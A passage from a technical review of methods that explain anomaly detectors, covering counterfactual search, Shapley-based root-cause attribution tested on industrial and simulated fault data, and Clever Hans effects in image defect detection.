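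The alternative is to add a plausibility requirement based on another model, such as a density estimate or an image generator. But that model also learned from limited data, so it can introduce its own errors.

### Searching a score that jumps

The Mahalanobis score is smooth, so gradient descent can find its counterfactuals. The score of Local Outlier Factor (LOF) can jump where a point's neighbours change. DCFO (Density-based Counterfactuals for Outliers), by Amico and colleagues, gets around this by searching one region at a time:

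1. List the outlier's nearest neighbours and the nearest neighbours of each of those. All positions with the same lists form a region, and within it the score is smooth almost everywhere.
2. Use a gradient-based optimizer to find the closest point below the threshold, with the lists held fixed.
3. If this point is in the same region, return it. If it is in a new region, the lists have changed, so repeat the search from there.
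4. If the search has already started from that region, continue from another point that the optimizer visited earlier.

The method does not need to map all the regions, which would take a lot of computation in high dimensions. In one example, the outlier has a LOF of 1.89 and the threshold is 1.10. The first search ends in another region with a LOF of 1.11, and a second search from there reaches 1.10.

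Amico and colleagues tested DCFO on 50 data sets with 2 to 124 features. They compared it with BayCon, which uses Bayesian optimization, and EACE, which uses a genetic algorithm. EACE keeps a population of candidate points and repeatedly varies the best ones, favoring those that change the detector's decision, lie in dense regions and stay near the boundary. The comparison also included a simple baseline that moved each outlier to the nearest normal point.

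| Method | Average validity, 50 data sets | Average distance, diabetes data |
|---|---|---|
| DCFO | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| BayCon | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| EACE | 0.38 | 1.7 |
| Nearest normal point | 0.88 | 2.2 |

DCFO found a valid counterfactual for every outlier and the closest ones on all but two data sets. EACE's distance on the diabetes data covers only the third of outliers for which it found a counterfactual. The baseline can fail because moving a point also changes the densities around its new position. In a ten-point example, moving the outlier onto a normal point gave both points a score of 1.56, above the threshold of 1.5.

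These counterfactuals can also be far from real normal cases. On the diabetes data, the nearest normal point was 2.2 away from an outlier on average, and DCFO's counterfactual was only 0.29 away, so the counterfactual was on average at least 1.9 away from any real normal case. This is an excellent result by the usual measure of proximity, but a doctor may not learn much from such a counterfactual about what a normal patient looks like.

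Amico and colleagues suggest a stricter cutoff to make counterfactuals more plausible, such as a LOF of 1.25 when the threshold is 1.5. Their experiments measured validity, proximity and diversity, so they don't show how much the stricter cutoff improves plausibility. The stricter cutoff doesn't require a second model, but it can't correct errors in LOF itself.

To keep counterfactuals actionable, DCFO lets users hold constant features that nobody can change, such as age. When Amico and colleagues held up to half of the features constant, chosen at random, average validity fell to 0.87, compared with 0.73 for BayCon. To keep counterfactuals diverse, DCFO returns at most one per region. The diversity measure is higher when counterfactuals are farther apart. For two counterfactuals separated by a distance d, it is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². In the two-sensor example, the pair (0, 1.82) and (2.12, 3) scores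 0.92, while the pair (0, 1.82) and (0.54, 2.22) scores 0.64.

Masking methods train a neural network to choose which features to change and by how much. One such method, M²OE, compares how isolated the point is before and after the change, using only the chosen features. This should make explanations sparser, but the network has to learn to recognize isolation in many combinations of features.

Lowering a point's anomaly score doesn't guarantee that the point has joined a group of normal cases. *ExDBSCAN* (2026) raises this objection to EACE and to masking methods. *ExDBSCAN* explains DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that labels isolated points as noise and gives no score. An ExDBSCAN counterfactual must connect a noise point to a dense cluster, which is a stronger requirement than getting below a threshold.

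### Repairing images and sensor signals

When an image has thousands of pixels, searching for a low anomaly score can produce something that looks like static. *AR-Pro* (Ji, Xue and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a diffusion model, which learns from normal examples to turn random noise into a realistic image step by step. The result is meant to be a repaired version of the anomaly.

Their method needs a detector whose score is a sum of one part per feature, plus possibly a general term. An autoencoder's reconstruction error has this form. Features whose parts exceed a threshold make up the anomalous region. A good repair should then have four properties:

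- The total anomaly score falls.
- The repair resembles the original outside the anomalous region.
- The score of the anomalous region falls.
- The score of the remaining region rises by no more than a set tolerance.

The first property is weaker than validity, because a score can fall and still stay above the threshold. At each step, AR-Pro nudges the image towards the four properties, then overwrites everything outside the anomalous region with a suitably noisy copy of the original. Ji and colleagues point out that this procedure doesn't guarantee the properties.

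AR-Pro was compared with the same kind of diffusion model without guidance on two collections of product photographs, VisA and MVTec, and on sensor data from three industrial test systems. On photographs of circuit boards, the unguided model reversed one board and left out a label on another, while AR-Pro kept these details. On both photo collections, AR-Pro's median changes outside the anomalous region were about 97% smaller than the unguided model's.

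Ji and colleagues also found that, on the sensor data, an average of 95% of guided repairs scored below a threshold derived from normal training data, compared with 3% of unguided repairs. Across images and sensor data combined, the average for guided repairs was 99%. However, guidance didn't improve similarity on all the sensor data. With a detector based on GPT-2, guided repairs differed more from the original outside the anomalous region than unguided ones on all three systems.

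These results show that AR-Pro's guidance works as intended, but success was measured with the same four properties that guide the repairs, computed with the same detector. They aren't independent evidence that the repairs are realistic or that the detector marked the right region. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that repair quality depends on both the detector and the generative model.

The repair can change only the marked region. Suppose we split the score of (0, 3) as Mayrhofer and Filzmoser do and mark sensor 2, which has all 25 points. The method then keeps sensor 1 at 0 and replaces sensor 2's reading with something near 0. The result is a very plausible normal reading, unlike the counterfactuals on the threshold. But if sensor 1 is stuck on a hot machine, the repair keeps the faulty value and replaces the correct one.

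### Several normal versions of one image

An anomaly can become normal in more than one way, but a single counterfactual shows only one of them. In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) train a generator to produce several counterfactuals for each anomaly. In one experiment, normal images showed either a red digit or a 1 in any colour. A green 7 could become normal as a red 7 or a green 1, and the generator produced both. A heatmap of the same 7 highlighted the horizontal bar that distinguishes it from a 1, but didn't show that its colour was also unusual.

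The generator trains against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic results. A third network learns to identify which kind of change the generator made, so the versions have to be distinguishable. Other terms in the training objective keep the changes small and push the anomaly score to the desired value.

Liznerski and colleagues tested the counterfactuals' normality and realism separately. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they treated one class, such as ships, as normal and the others as anomalies. Scores from a detector called HSC did not distinguish the counterfactuals from real normal images (AUROC 49.9%). But by a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ, the counterfactuals were three times as far from normal images as the anomalies were. For another detector, an ordinary classifier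 trained with unrelated images as examples of anomalies, they were 1.16 times as far.

So the counterfactuals had normal scores without being realistic, even though one network was meant to make them realistic. Another test supports this. When Liznerski and colleagues retrained HSC with counterfactuals instead of the normal photographs, its AUROC fell from 95.9% to 54.8%, not much better than guessing. They call the counterfactuals viable training samples because most results were above chance, but this seems generous for CIFAR-10.

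Handwritten digits gave almost the opposite result. For the classifier, the counterfactuals were less than half as far from normal images as the anomalies were, and retraining with them lowered AUROC only from 97.7% to 91.3%. But the classifier's scores still separated the counterfactuals from real normal digits with an AUROC of 72%. Liznerski and colleagues suspect this was due to the requirement to produce different versions, since there may be few normal ways to redraw a given digit.

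A poor counterfactual can also reveal a poor detector. When Liznerski and colleagues trained a classifier using only blue digits as anomalies, the generator couldn't make convincing normal versions of digits in other colours because the classifier had not learned what made those digits anomalous.

### Time series

A counterfactual for a time series has to fit the data before it. Sulem and colleagues change only a short window containing the anomaly, and return a set of alternatives so users can see how the score varies. Their main method, ICE, starts from the anomaly and uses gradient descent to lower the score, with penalties for large changes and abrupt jumps. It saves valid versions along the way and returns a selection. A variant, DPE, blurs the anomalous values together with neighbouring ones instead of changing them freely. For detectors without gradients, a separate forecasting model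 generates possible continuations of the earlier data, and the method keeps those the detector classifies as normal.

These approaches trade off closeness to the anomaly against plausibility. The table shows how far the counterfactuals were from the anomaly and from the middle forecast, which stood in for normal behaviour. The results are for a detector called NCAD on performance data from internet companies.

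| Method | Distance from the anomaly | Distance from the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 3.1 | 15.3 |
| DPE | 5.9 | 2.2 |
| Forecast samples | 32.1 | 0.2 |

The forecast samples look by far the most plausible, but Sulem and colleagues say this is expected because the same forecasting model generated the samples and the measure of plausibility. If the model misses a weekly pattern, for example, its samples will miss it too and still be rated highly plausible. The smoothness penalty can also misjudge plausibility, because some normal signals are rough.

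ICE failed to find a valid counterfactual for 20% of these anomalies, and DPE failed for 4%. On server data with 38 dimensions, Sulem and colleagues also tested versions that change only a few dimensions. With the USAD detector, 61% to 68% of the dimensions these versions changed were labelled anomalous, but they left at least 72% of the labelled dimensions unchanged.

Searching separately for each anomaly takes time. In *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning*, Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026) instead train an agent once, and it then produces counterfactuals for a time series model in a single pass. They report high validity and strong plausibility on 13 data sets, using several anomaly detection measures to test plausibility.

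Der, Yeh and colleagues (2024) take a different approach in *PUPAE*. They found that doctors, engineers and scientists often describe an anomaly as something that would be like a known normal pattern except for a particular distortion, so PUPAE produces explanations in that form. For one anomaly in electricity demand, it reported that the data would be like those of 23 January 2013 except for a spike at 4:30 am.

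PUPAE finds a similar stretch of normal data and tries eight operations on the anomaly, such as smoothing it, stretching it in time, removing a trend or ignoring a short section. It chooses the operation that reduces the distance to the normal data by the largest proportion, with penalties for operations that would otherwise be chosen too easily. In one heart recording, allowing for shifts in timing reduced the distance from 15.3 to 2.3. A cardiologist confirmed that the anomaly was a short beat followed by a long one, a known irregularity.

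PUPAE compares the anomaly with data that actually occurred, which largely avoids the problem of unreal normal cases. However, it doesn't use the detector's score, and its formula doesn't require the altered anomaly to fall below the detector's threshold. It can therefore explain how the signal differs from normal data even if the detector raised the alarm for another reason.

Der and colleagues inserted known distortions into 9,600 time series. Their detector found 7,831 of the distortions, and PUPAE correctly identified the type in 84% of these. It identified added noise and stretching every time, but sudden steps only 57% of the time and warped timing only 44%. Each series contained a single distortion that corresponded to one of PUPAE's operations. Real faults may combine several distortions or match none of PUPAE's operations.

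Answers to counterfactual questions in ordinary language need a separate check against the anomaly score. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a system that explains video anomalies in words. For an earthquake video, it reported a sudden car accident, and when asked to imagine the scene without the earthquake, it described a normal street. The anomaly score had stayed below 0.2 throughout the video in both cases, so although the counterfactual seemed successful, the explanation described an anomaly that the score didn't reflect.

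### From a normal reading to a recommended action

Recourse means advice on how to turn an unfavourable result into a favourable one, such as getting a rejected loan application approved. For anomalies, the favourable result is a return to normal. CARAT, a neural network for tables of categorical data, gives such advice but does not account for how the features influence one another. This omission is a serious limitation for time series, where a change at one moment affects later values.

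*Algorithmic Recourse in Abnormal Multivariate Time Series* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents RecAD, a method designed to account for these effects. RecAD first learns how past values predict each new value, and treats the part they don't predict as an outside disturbance. It then searches for a change to the disturbance that would keep the scores below the threshold for the following period, favoring changes that leave the disturbance as likely as possible.

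For example, suppose each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus a disturbance, and a disturbance of 5 occurs. It adds 5 to the first value, 4 to the next, 3.2 to the one after that, and so on. A counterfactual that treats the values separately would have to correct all of them, but RecAD can correct that disturbance and recalculate the later values. In a computing cluster, the recommendation might be to free up memory on one machine.

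RecAD's answer depends on the learned relations being right. It also assumes that an outside disturbance caused the anomaly and that the relations themselves still hold, which may not be true if a machine is broken. A relation that predicts well may not describe what would happen after an intervention. Whether it does is a causal question that can't be settled using the anomaly score.

### When a second detector judges plausibility

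Counterfactual methods for classifiers often use anomaly detectors to filter out unrealistic counterfactuals. de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026), in *P²CE*, show an example in which the closest counterfactual lies outside the data, and their method uses an isolation forest to exclude such points during the search. This produces different counterfactuals from finding the closest ones first and then deleting the implausible ones. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) also puts a firm limit on the isolation forest's score.

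A different detector may still flag a counterfactual that passes such a filter as anomalous. Ali (2026), in *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse*, tested this by using some detectors during the search and reserving others for checking. The table shows the results on credit data. The Gaussian mixture, which estimates the density of the data, was not used in the search.

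| Filter during the search | Cases with a counterfactual | Flagged by LOF | Flagged by the Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 47% | 56% |
| LOF | 89% | 4% | 50% |
| LOF, isolation forest and nearest neighbours | 32% | 4% | 13% |

With the LOF filter, LOF itself flagged almost none of the counterfactuals, but the Gaussian mixture still flagged half of them and an isolation forest flagged 83%. Using three filters worked much better, but the search then found no counterfactual for two thirds of the cases. Part of the improvement came from dropping difficult cases. Among 540 cases where the search succeeded both with and without the three filters, the share flagged by the Gaussian mixture fell by 17 percentage points, compared with 43 in the table. The counterfactuals for these cases also required larger changes.

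When the model being explained is itself an anomaly detector, the second detector may disagree with it about what is normal, and the counterfactual then no longer describes the first detector alone. If a company trusts the second detector more, it could use that one to raise the alarms. Showing a real normal case next to the anomaly avoids choosing between the detectors, but that case will usually differ more from the anomaly than a counterfactual would. On the diabetes data, the nearest real normal case was more than seven times as far from the outlier as DCFO's counterfactual.

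## How often do these explanations find the feature that went wrong?

We need a record of the fault to check whether an explanation names the faulty sensor. Researchers can inject a fault, operators can stage an attack and log what they changed, technicians can label past failures, or benchmark designers can generate data from rules that determine the right answer. We also need to compare the explanation with random guessing, because a random list of three sensors includes the faulty one 30% of the time in a system with ten sensors but 6% in a system with 51.

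### An injected fault in one of two sensors

In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) simulated two sensors and added a constant to one sensor's readings, so they knew which readings were faulty. They scored each group of sensors by the negative logarithm of its normal probability density. They asked whether a sensor's Shapley value reveals a fault better than the sensor's own score.

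When the sensors are independent, the two tests are the same. The joint density is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and adding a sensor to any group raises the group's score by that sensor's own score. The Shapley value averages these equal increases, so it equals the sensor's own score. In simulations with 20 million readings, the two tests had identical error rates. But a sensor's own score takes one calculation, while exact Shapley values for 51 sensors would require scoring more than two quadrillion combinations of sensors.

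With correlated sensors, the tests can disagree. Suppose sensor 1 is healthy and reads its mean, sensor 2 is off by a, and their correlation is r. Measured by squared Mahalanobis distance, sensor 1 alone scores 0, sensor 2 alone scores a², and both together score a² / (1 − r²). Adding sensor 1 to sensor 2 therefore raises the score by

a² / (1 − r²) − a² = r²a² / (1 − r²).

Sensor 1's Shapley value is half of this increase, because sensor 1 adds nothing when it comes first. For the reading (0, 3), the increase is 16, so sensor 1's Shapley value is 8, as in the attribution (8, 17) from Takeishi and Kawahara's definition. If sensor 2 were off by 10 instead of 3, sensor 1's value would be 89.

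A large enough fault in sensor 2 will push sensor 1's Shapley value above any threshold. In Blum and colleagues' simulation, which also used a correlation of 0.8, the probability of wrongly flagging the healthy sensor approached one as the fault grew. When they used the healthy sensor's own score instead, this probability stayed low because the faulty sensor's reading doesn't affect that score.

The problem comes from comparing each Shapley value with a fixed threshold. In this example, sensor 1's share of the total is always r²/2, or 32%, so ranking the sensors by Shapley value would still put sensor 2 first. With two sensors, the difference between the Shapley values always equals the difference between the sensors' own scores, so ranking by either gives the same order.

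### Attacks on a water treatment plant

A widely used data set with recorded faults comes from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small but realistic treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators. The plant ran normally for seven days. Over the next four, its operators attacked it by manipulating chosen components and recorded which ones.

*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests several explanation methods on these attacks and on MSDS, a data set with ten measurements from a cloud computing system into which scripts had injected faults. Its main measure is top-3 recall, the share of the faulty components that appear among the three highest-ranked, averaged over all anomalies. The table adds the recall expected from a random ranking.

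| Method | SWaT, top 3 | SWaT, top 10 | MSDS, top 3 | MSDS, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.059 | 0.196 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.055 | 0.138 | 0.311 | 0.467 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.601 | 0.915 | 0.986 |
| Conditional attribution | 0.537 | 0.694 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| RCD (causal) | 0.000 | 0.300 | 0.573 | 0.984 |
| CIRCA (causal) | 0.000 | 0.300 | 0.860 | 0.917 |
| AERCA (causal) | 0.290 | 0.455 | 0.908 | 0.974 |

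KernelSHAP did no better than guessing on either data set. Its recall was 0.055 on SWaT, where a random ranking would average 0.059 (3/51), and 0.311 on MSDS, where a random ranking would average 0.300 (3/10). Mishra and colleagues also report top-10 recall for MSDS, but every method scores 1.000 because the data set has only ten variables and any top-10 list includes them all.

KernelSHAP may have struggled because the detector receives 50 time steps at once, or 2,550 values for SWaT. ShaTS, a version of SHAP for time series, groups the values in advance, for example by sensor, and computes a Shapley value for each group. Grouping probably accounts for much of the improvement from 0.055 to 0.393.

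Mishra and colleagues ran KernelSHAP and ShaTS themselves, and researchers usually know how to get the best results from their own method. The figures for the causal methods match, to three decimals, those in *Root Cause Analysis of Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series* (Han, Absar and colleagues, 2025), and seem to come from there. That paper used 20 test sequences from SWaT and a different formula for recall. The zeros for RCD and CIRCA therefore don't show that these methods would do worse than KernelSHAP in the same test.

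SWaT is difficult even for Han and colleagues' own method, AERCA, which ranked a faulty variable first in at least 99% of cases on four simulated data sets but in only 22% on SWaT. They suspect that the plant violates the assumptions of all the methods they tested, for example because some influences act instantly or come from unmeasured variables.

### Replacing one sensor at a time

The conditional method doesn't compute Shapley values. For each sensor, it does the following:

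1. Search the normal data for the three stretches in which all the *other* sensors behaved most as they do now.
2. Replace the sensor's values with its values from each of these stretches.
3. Run the detector again and record the average fall in the anomaly score.

A neural network first compresses each stretch into eight numbers to make the search manageable. The method then ranks sensors by how much replacing them lowers the score.

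When SHAP's background consists of the readings closest to the anomaly, the faulty value can distort which readings are chosen. Leaving the examined sensor out of the search helps, but only when that sensor is the faulty one. Suppose sensor 2 has drifted to 3 on a machine at its usual temperature. When the method examines sensor 1, it looks for times when sensor 2 read about 3, finds times when the machine was hot, and replaces sensor 1's reading with about 2.4. With exact conditional distributions, the reading (0, 3) gives sensor 1 an attribution of 15 and sensor 2 an attribution of 24, so the healthy sensor still gets a large share. One faulty sensor should distort the search much less when the search also compares 49 healthy ones.

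Replacing each sensor with random normal values instead gives (−2.8, 22.2). Mishra and colleagues prove a limit on how far the two kinds of attribution can differ for sensor j:

|φ_j(conditional) − φ_j(marginal)| ≤ L · W₁.

Here L is the most the score can change when sensor j changes by one unit. W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance values must move to turn sensor j's overall distribution into its distribution given the other sensors. Both attributions average the same score function, but over different replacement values, and moving a value changes its score by at most L times the distance moved.

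For sensor 1, the overall distribution is centred on 0 and the conditional one on 2.4, and W₁ is 2.4. For sensor 2, both are centred on 0 and W₁ is only 0.32. The choice of replacement matters much more for sensor 1, where the actual gap is 17.8, than for sensor 2, where it is 1.8. The limit is loose. If sensor 1 ranges from −3 to 5, L is 30 and the limit is 72, about four times the actual gap.

Mishra and colleagues call the gap the bias of marginal attribution, a name that implies the conditional answer is right. The proof shows only that the two answers must be close when the other sensors carry little information about sensor j. It doesn't show which answer is better at finding faults.

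An operator who checked the conditional method's top three components would have found everything the attackers manipulated in 17 of 36 attacks, part of it in five, and none of it in 14. Even when a manipulated component was in the top three, it didn't always stand out. In one attack, the manipulated pump received only 9% of the total attribution.

The results also depend on how the data is compressed and how long each stretch of data is. With UMAP, another way of compressing the data, top-3 recall was 0.481, and the method completely missed four attacks that it had fully identified with the neural network. Using stretches of 200 time steps instead of 50 reduced recall from 0.537 to 0.287. But the method still outperformed ShaTS with all five detectors Mishra and colleagues tried.

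### The timing of the explanation

*Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) mainly compares existing methods. The researchers used 156 manipulations with known targets: 43 from SWaT, 24 from a water distribution system called WADI, and 89 from a simulated chemical plant. They ranked all components by attribution and divided the manipulated component's rank by the number of components. Lower scores are better, and guessing would average about 0.5.

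When the detector first raised an alarm, SHAP gave the manipulated component an average normalized rank of 0.19 to 0.22, depending on the detector. That is clearly better than guessing, but it means about tenth place in a plant with 51 components. Ranking the components by the detector's own prediction errors did better, at 0.14 to 0.19, but the component with the largest error was the manipulated one in only 24% to 39% of detected attacks.

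Earlier work reported that the largest errors correctly located eight of ten SWaT attacks, but Fung and colleagues point out that it left out the other attacks in the data set. Fung and colleagues ran SHAP on the predicted value of the component with the largest error, whereas Mishra and colleagues explained a score for the whole plant. This difference may be one reason SHAP did better than guessing in one study and not in the other, so a single figure for SHAP's accuracy would be misleading.

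Much of the difficulty came from timing. The detectors used the previous 50 time steps to predict the next one. If the alarm comes immediately, those steps contain almost no data from the attack for the explanation to use. If it comes much later, they no longer include the start of the attack, and other parts of the plant have reacted. In one SWaT attack, the operators set a chemical sensor to a false value, which shut down a filtering stage. The sensor's own error wasn't large enough to trigger an alarm, and the detector only detected the attack more than 100 seconds later, as the plant responded.

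SHAP did best when the alarm came 50 to 99 steps after the attack started, so that the data began close to the start of the attack. Its average rank was then between 0.07 and 0.11. But each detector raised only nine to twelve of its roughly 90 to 110 alarms in that period. An operator responding to an alarm can't choose a better moment for the explanation, as an engineer investigating afterwards can. Combining several attribution methods also gave better results than any single one.

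These results limit what we can conclude from Blum and colleagues' simulation, where scoring each sensor by itself worked well. Two of the detectors that Fung and colleagues tested model each component separately, and ranking components by those detectors' scores gave the worst results, 0.30 and 0.38. In Blum and colleagues' simulation, the fault changed only one of the two sensors. In a real plant, the controllers react to a false reading, and soon many healthy components have unusual values. A detector that ignores the relations between components can't recognize these values as normal responses.

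The same difference probably makes tests with injected faults too optimistic in general. Takeishi and Kawahara, for instance, changed one feature of a normal reading and left the others unchanged. This is realistic for a sensor that only records data, but much less so for one that controls a valve.

### What technicians marked as relevant

Expert labels are closer to practice, but they can measure something other than the location of the fault. Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, studied a ventilation unit with a failing temperature sensor and a small aircraft whose fuel pump partly failed in flight. Technicians marked the measurements that were relevant to diagnosing each fault. With D measurements, the error of an explanation is

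(1/D) · Σ_d |b_d − β_d|,

where b_d is the attribution of measurement d. The label β_d is 1/n for each of the n relevant measurements and 0 for the others. The table shows average errors in percent, and the last row gives the error of an explanation that assigns zero to everything.

| Explanation | Ventilation unit (12 measurements) | Aircraft (16 measurements) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 7.5 | 6.0 |
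| SHAP | 13.1 | 7.4 |
| LIME | 13.8 | 12.8 |
| Zero for every measurement | 8.3 | 6.3 |

Integrated gradients, which Sipple and Youssef recommend, had the lowest error in both cases, but it was only slightly better than an empty explanation. SHAP and LIME were worse than an empty explanation. LIME's error on the aircraft data was above 12.5%, the maximum if the attributions are positive and add up to at most 1, so its attributions were presumably on a different scale from the one this measure assumes.

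An explanation can rank the right measurement first and still have a higher error than an empty explanation. Suppose one of twelve measurements is relevant, and an explanation gives it 40% and spreads the other 60% over the rest. Its error is 10%, compared with 8.3% for the empty explanation, but top-3 recall would count it as a complete success. The ranking is more informative than the error for an engineer who wants to know where to look first.

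The choice of baseline may also explain part of the difference. Sipple and Youssef compare each anomaly with the closest of a set of clearly normal readings, chosen to cover all the ways the equipment normally operates. This suits a unit that switches between heating and cooling, and it might have helped SHAP too. Each of the two data sets had over 400 anomalous readings, but they all came from a single fault, so the results cover only two faults.

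The technicians' labels also describe symptoms. When the temperature sensor failed, the airflow was too high, the hot water valve stayed open and the room temperature reading was too low. All three could help a technician diagnose the fault, but the valve and the airflow sensor weren't broken. An explanation can therefore do well on this test without distinguishing the broken part from its effects.

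Mishra and colleagues asked process engineers to assess their method's explanations of anomalies at a blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. The engineers confirmed that the explanations identified the right groups of sensors for nearly all the anomalies they examined. This is encouraging, but the paper doesn't include a count, and people may find it easier to agree with a plausible explanation than to reach the same one independently.

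### Broken logic gates

Digital circuits allow an exact answer, because we can calculate how every input affects every output. *Evaluating Anomaly Explanations Using Ground Truth* (2024) uses four circuits with 5 to 14 inputs. The researchers replaced one logic gate at a time with its opposite and listed the outputs for all possible inputs. They counted a case as anomalous if any output differed from the intact circuit's.

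An algorithm finds the correct explanation by working backwards from the circuit's output. At each gate, it looks for the smallest set of incoming signals that would change the gate's result if flipped, and it continues until it reaches the circuit's inputs. In one example, the faulty gate is an AND gate that should be a NAND gate, and all five inputs are 0. Flipping the fifth input would change the faulty gate's result and then the output, so the correct explanation is that input alone.

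KernelSHAP and a related sampling method both did significantly better than LIME. The main measure was R-precision, the share of correct features among the top R, where R is the number of correct features. On the smallest circuit, KernelSHAP scored 0.80 and the sampling method 0.79. Guessing would score 0.2 if one of the five inputs were influential and 0.4 if two were. LIME also did significantly worse when the researchers added up to six irrelevant inputs.

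An earlier test by Tritscher and colleagues also used logical rules to determine the relevant features, but it gave no credit for partly correct explanations. R-precision gives partial credit, which makes it more useful when several features are relevant.

However, the fifth input in the example is working correctly. The gate is broken, so replacing whatever supplies that input would not fix the circuit. *Evaluating Anomaly Explanations Using Ground Truth* explicitly excludes diagnosing faulty gates. The benchmark can therefore show with certainty whether an explanation identifies the inputs that influence a wrong output, but not whether it identifies the broken part.

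### Why a falling score is not enough

When no record of the fault exists, researchers often check whether replacing the top-ranked features lowers the anomaly score, as Antwarg and colleagues did. This tests whether the explanation is faithful to the detector, but not whether it identifies the fault.

Suppose the reading (0, 3) comes from a hot machine on which sensor 1 is stuck and should read 2.4. Correcting sensor 1 lowers the score from 25 to 9, but replacing sensor 2's correct reading with its mean lowers the score to 0. An explanation attributing the anomaly to the healthy sensor would therefore do better in this test than one attributing it to the broken sensor. No test that uses only the reading and the detector can distinguish this fault from a drift in sensor 2.

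In *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process*, Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues used a more thorough version of this test on a simulated steel mill with 42 variables. For each anomaly, they replaced 20 randomly chosen variables with typical values and measured how much the score fell, and they repeated this 100 times. An explanation counts as faithful if the score falls more when the replaced variables have a larger total attribution.

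SHAP did best with all eight detectors, and counterfactuals mostly did worst. The comparison favours SHAP somewhat, because its attributions come from the same kind of replacements. Counterfactuals are not attributions, so Jakubowski and colleagues had to convert them by taking the difference between the anomaly and its counterfactual. This conversion gives a variable a small attribution when its change is small, even though a small change can lower the score a lot.

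The simulation included four kinds of fault, such as worn bearings and failing motors, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong in each case. They used this information to evaluate the detectors but not to measure the faithfulness of the explanations. The isolation forest detected none of the 37 motor failures, yet SHAP's explanations of its scores could still count as faithful.

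## What do explanations show when the detector relies on the wrong features?

When a detector flags the right cases because of the wrong features, its test results look good, so the problem is harder to notice than with the isolation forest that missed all 37 motor failures.

Researchers call a model's reliance on the wrong features the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small, unintended changes in his handler's expression and posture. A detector can likewise perform well by relying on an irrelevant pattern, but only while that pattern remains in the data. Ordinary testing rarely reveals this because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes,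 test data often contain the same misleading patterns as the training data.

An explanation might reveal that a detector relies on the wrong features, but a strange explanation can also mean that the explanation misrepresents the detector. Suppose a heatmap attributes an alarm about a cracked bottle to the table underneath. The detector may be responding to the table, in which case the heatmap is faithful and has exposed a bad detector, or it may be responding to the crack, in which case the heatmap is unfaithful. The heatmap looks the same either way, so someone has to change the table and run the detector again to find out which is true.

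### Fine detail in product photographs

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) explained a detector of manufacturing defects and then changed its input. The results below come from this preprint, which became the 2025 *Nature Machine Intelligence* article *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

The detector, D2Neighbors, compares a photograph pixel by pixel with photographs of good products. Its score is a soft minimum of the squared distances to these training images, so the closest ones count most. The study covered bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood, the five of MVTec's 15 product categories in which this simple detector had an F1 score of about 0.9 or more. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found, and a perfect detector scores 1.

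Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a score by working backwards through the model. At each step, it divides a unit's share of the score among the units that feed into it, roughly in proportion to their contributions, until it reaches the input. D2Neighbors needs only two steps:

1. Divide the score among the training images, with the largest shares for the closest ones.
2. Divide each training image's share among the pixels, in proportion to the squared difference at each pixel.

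Pixel i then receives

R_i = Σ_j R_j · (x_i − u_ji)² / ‖x − u_j‖²,

where u_j is training image j and R_j is its share of the score.

The resulting heatmaps mostly marked the real defects, with a fainter response elsewhere. That faint response can add up to almost as much as the response to the defect. The images have 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total. Suppose a defect covers 500 of them and differs from the closest good product by 1 at each, while every other pixel differs by 0.1. After squaring, each background pixel contributes 100 times less than a defect pixel, but the background contributes 497 in total, compared with 500 for the defect.

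Kauffmann and colleagues therefore also split the score by spatial frequency. They use the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine texture. The squared distance is the same whether we sum it over pixels or wave patterns, so the split changes the explanation but not the detector.

For two sensor readings, the transform gives their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The squared Mahalanobis distance of (0, 3) then splits into 2.5 from the sum and 22.5 from the difference. An engineer can see from this that the alarm comes mostly from a disagreement between the sensors, whereas the split by sensor, (0, 25), attributes the whole distance to sensor 2.

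In the photographs, the real defects appeared mostly in the middle frequencies. The high frequencies contained harmless detail, such as the edge of a bottle, the printing on a capsule, specks on a pill, the grain of wood and the bristles of a toothbrush.

### A harmless change in resizing

To test whether this mattered, Kauffmann and colleagues changed how the software shrinks the original photographs. The first method keeps single pixels from the large image, which leaves speckle, while the second uses antialiasing to smooth it away.

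Image quality improved, but D2Neighbors' F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. With less fine detail in the images, all anomaly scores fell, and many defective products dropped below the threshold. The table also includes versions of D2Neighbors that sum absolute differences or fourth powers instead of squares.

| Detector | Original resizing | New resizing | New resizing, with blur |
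|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, squares | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

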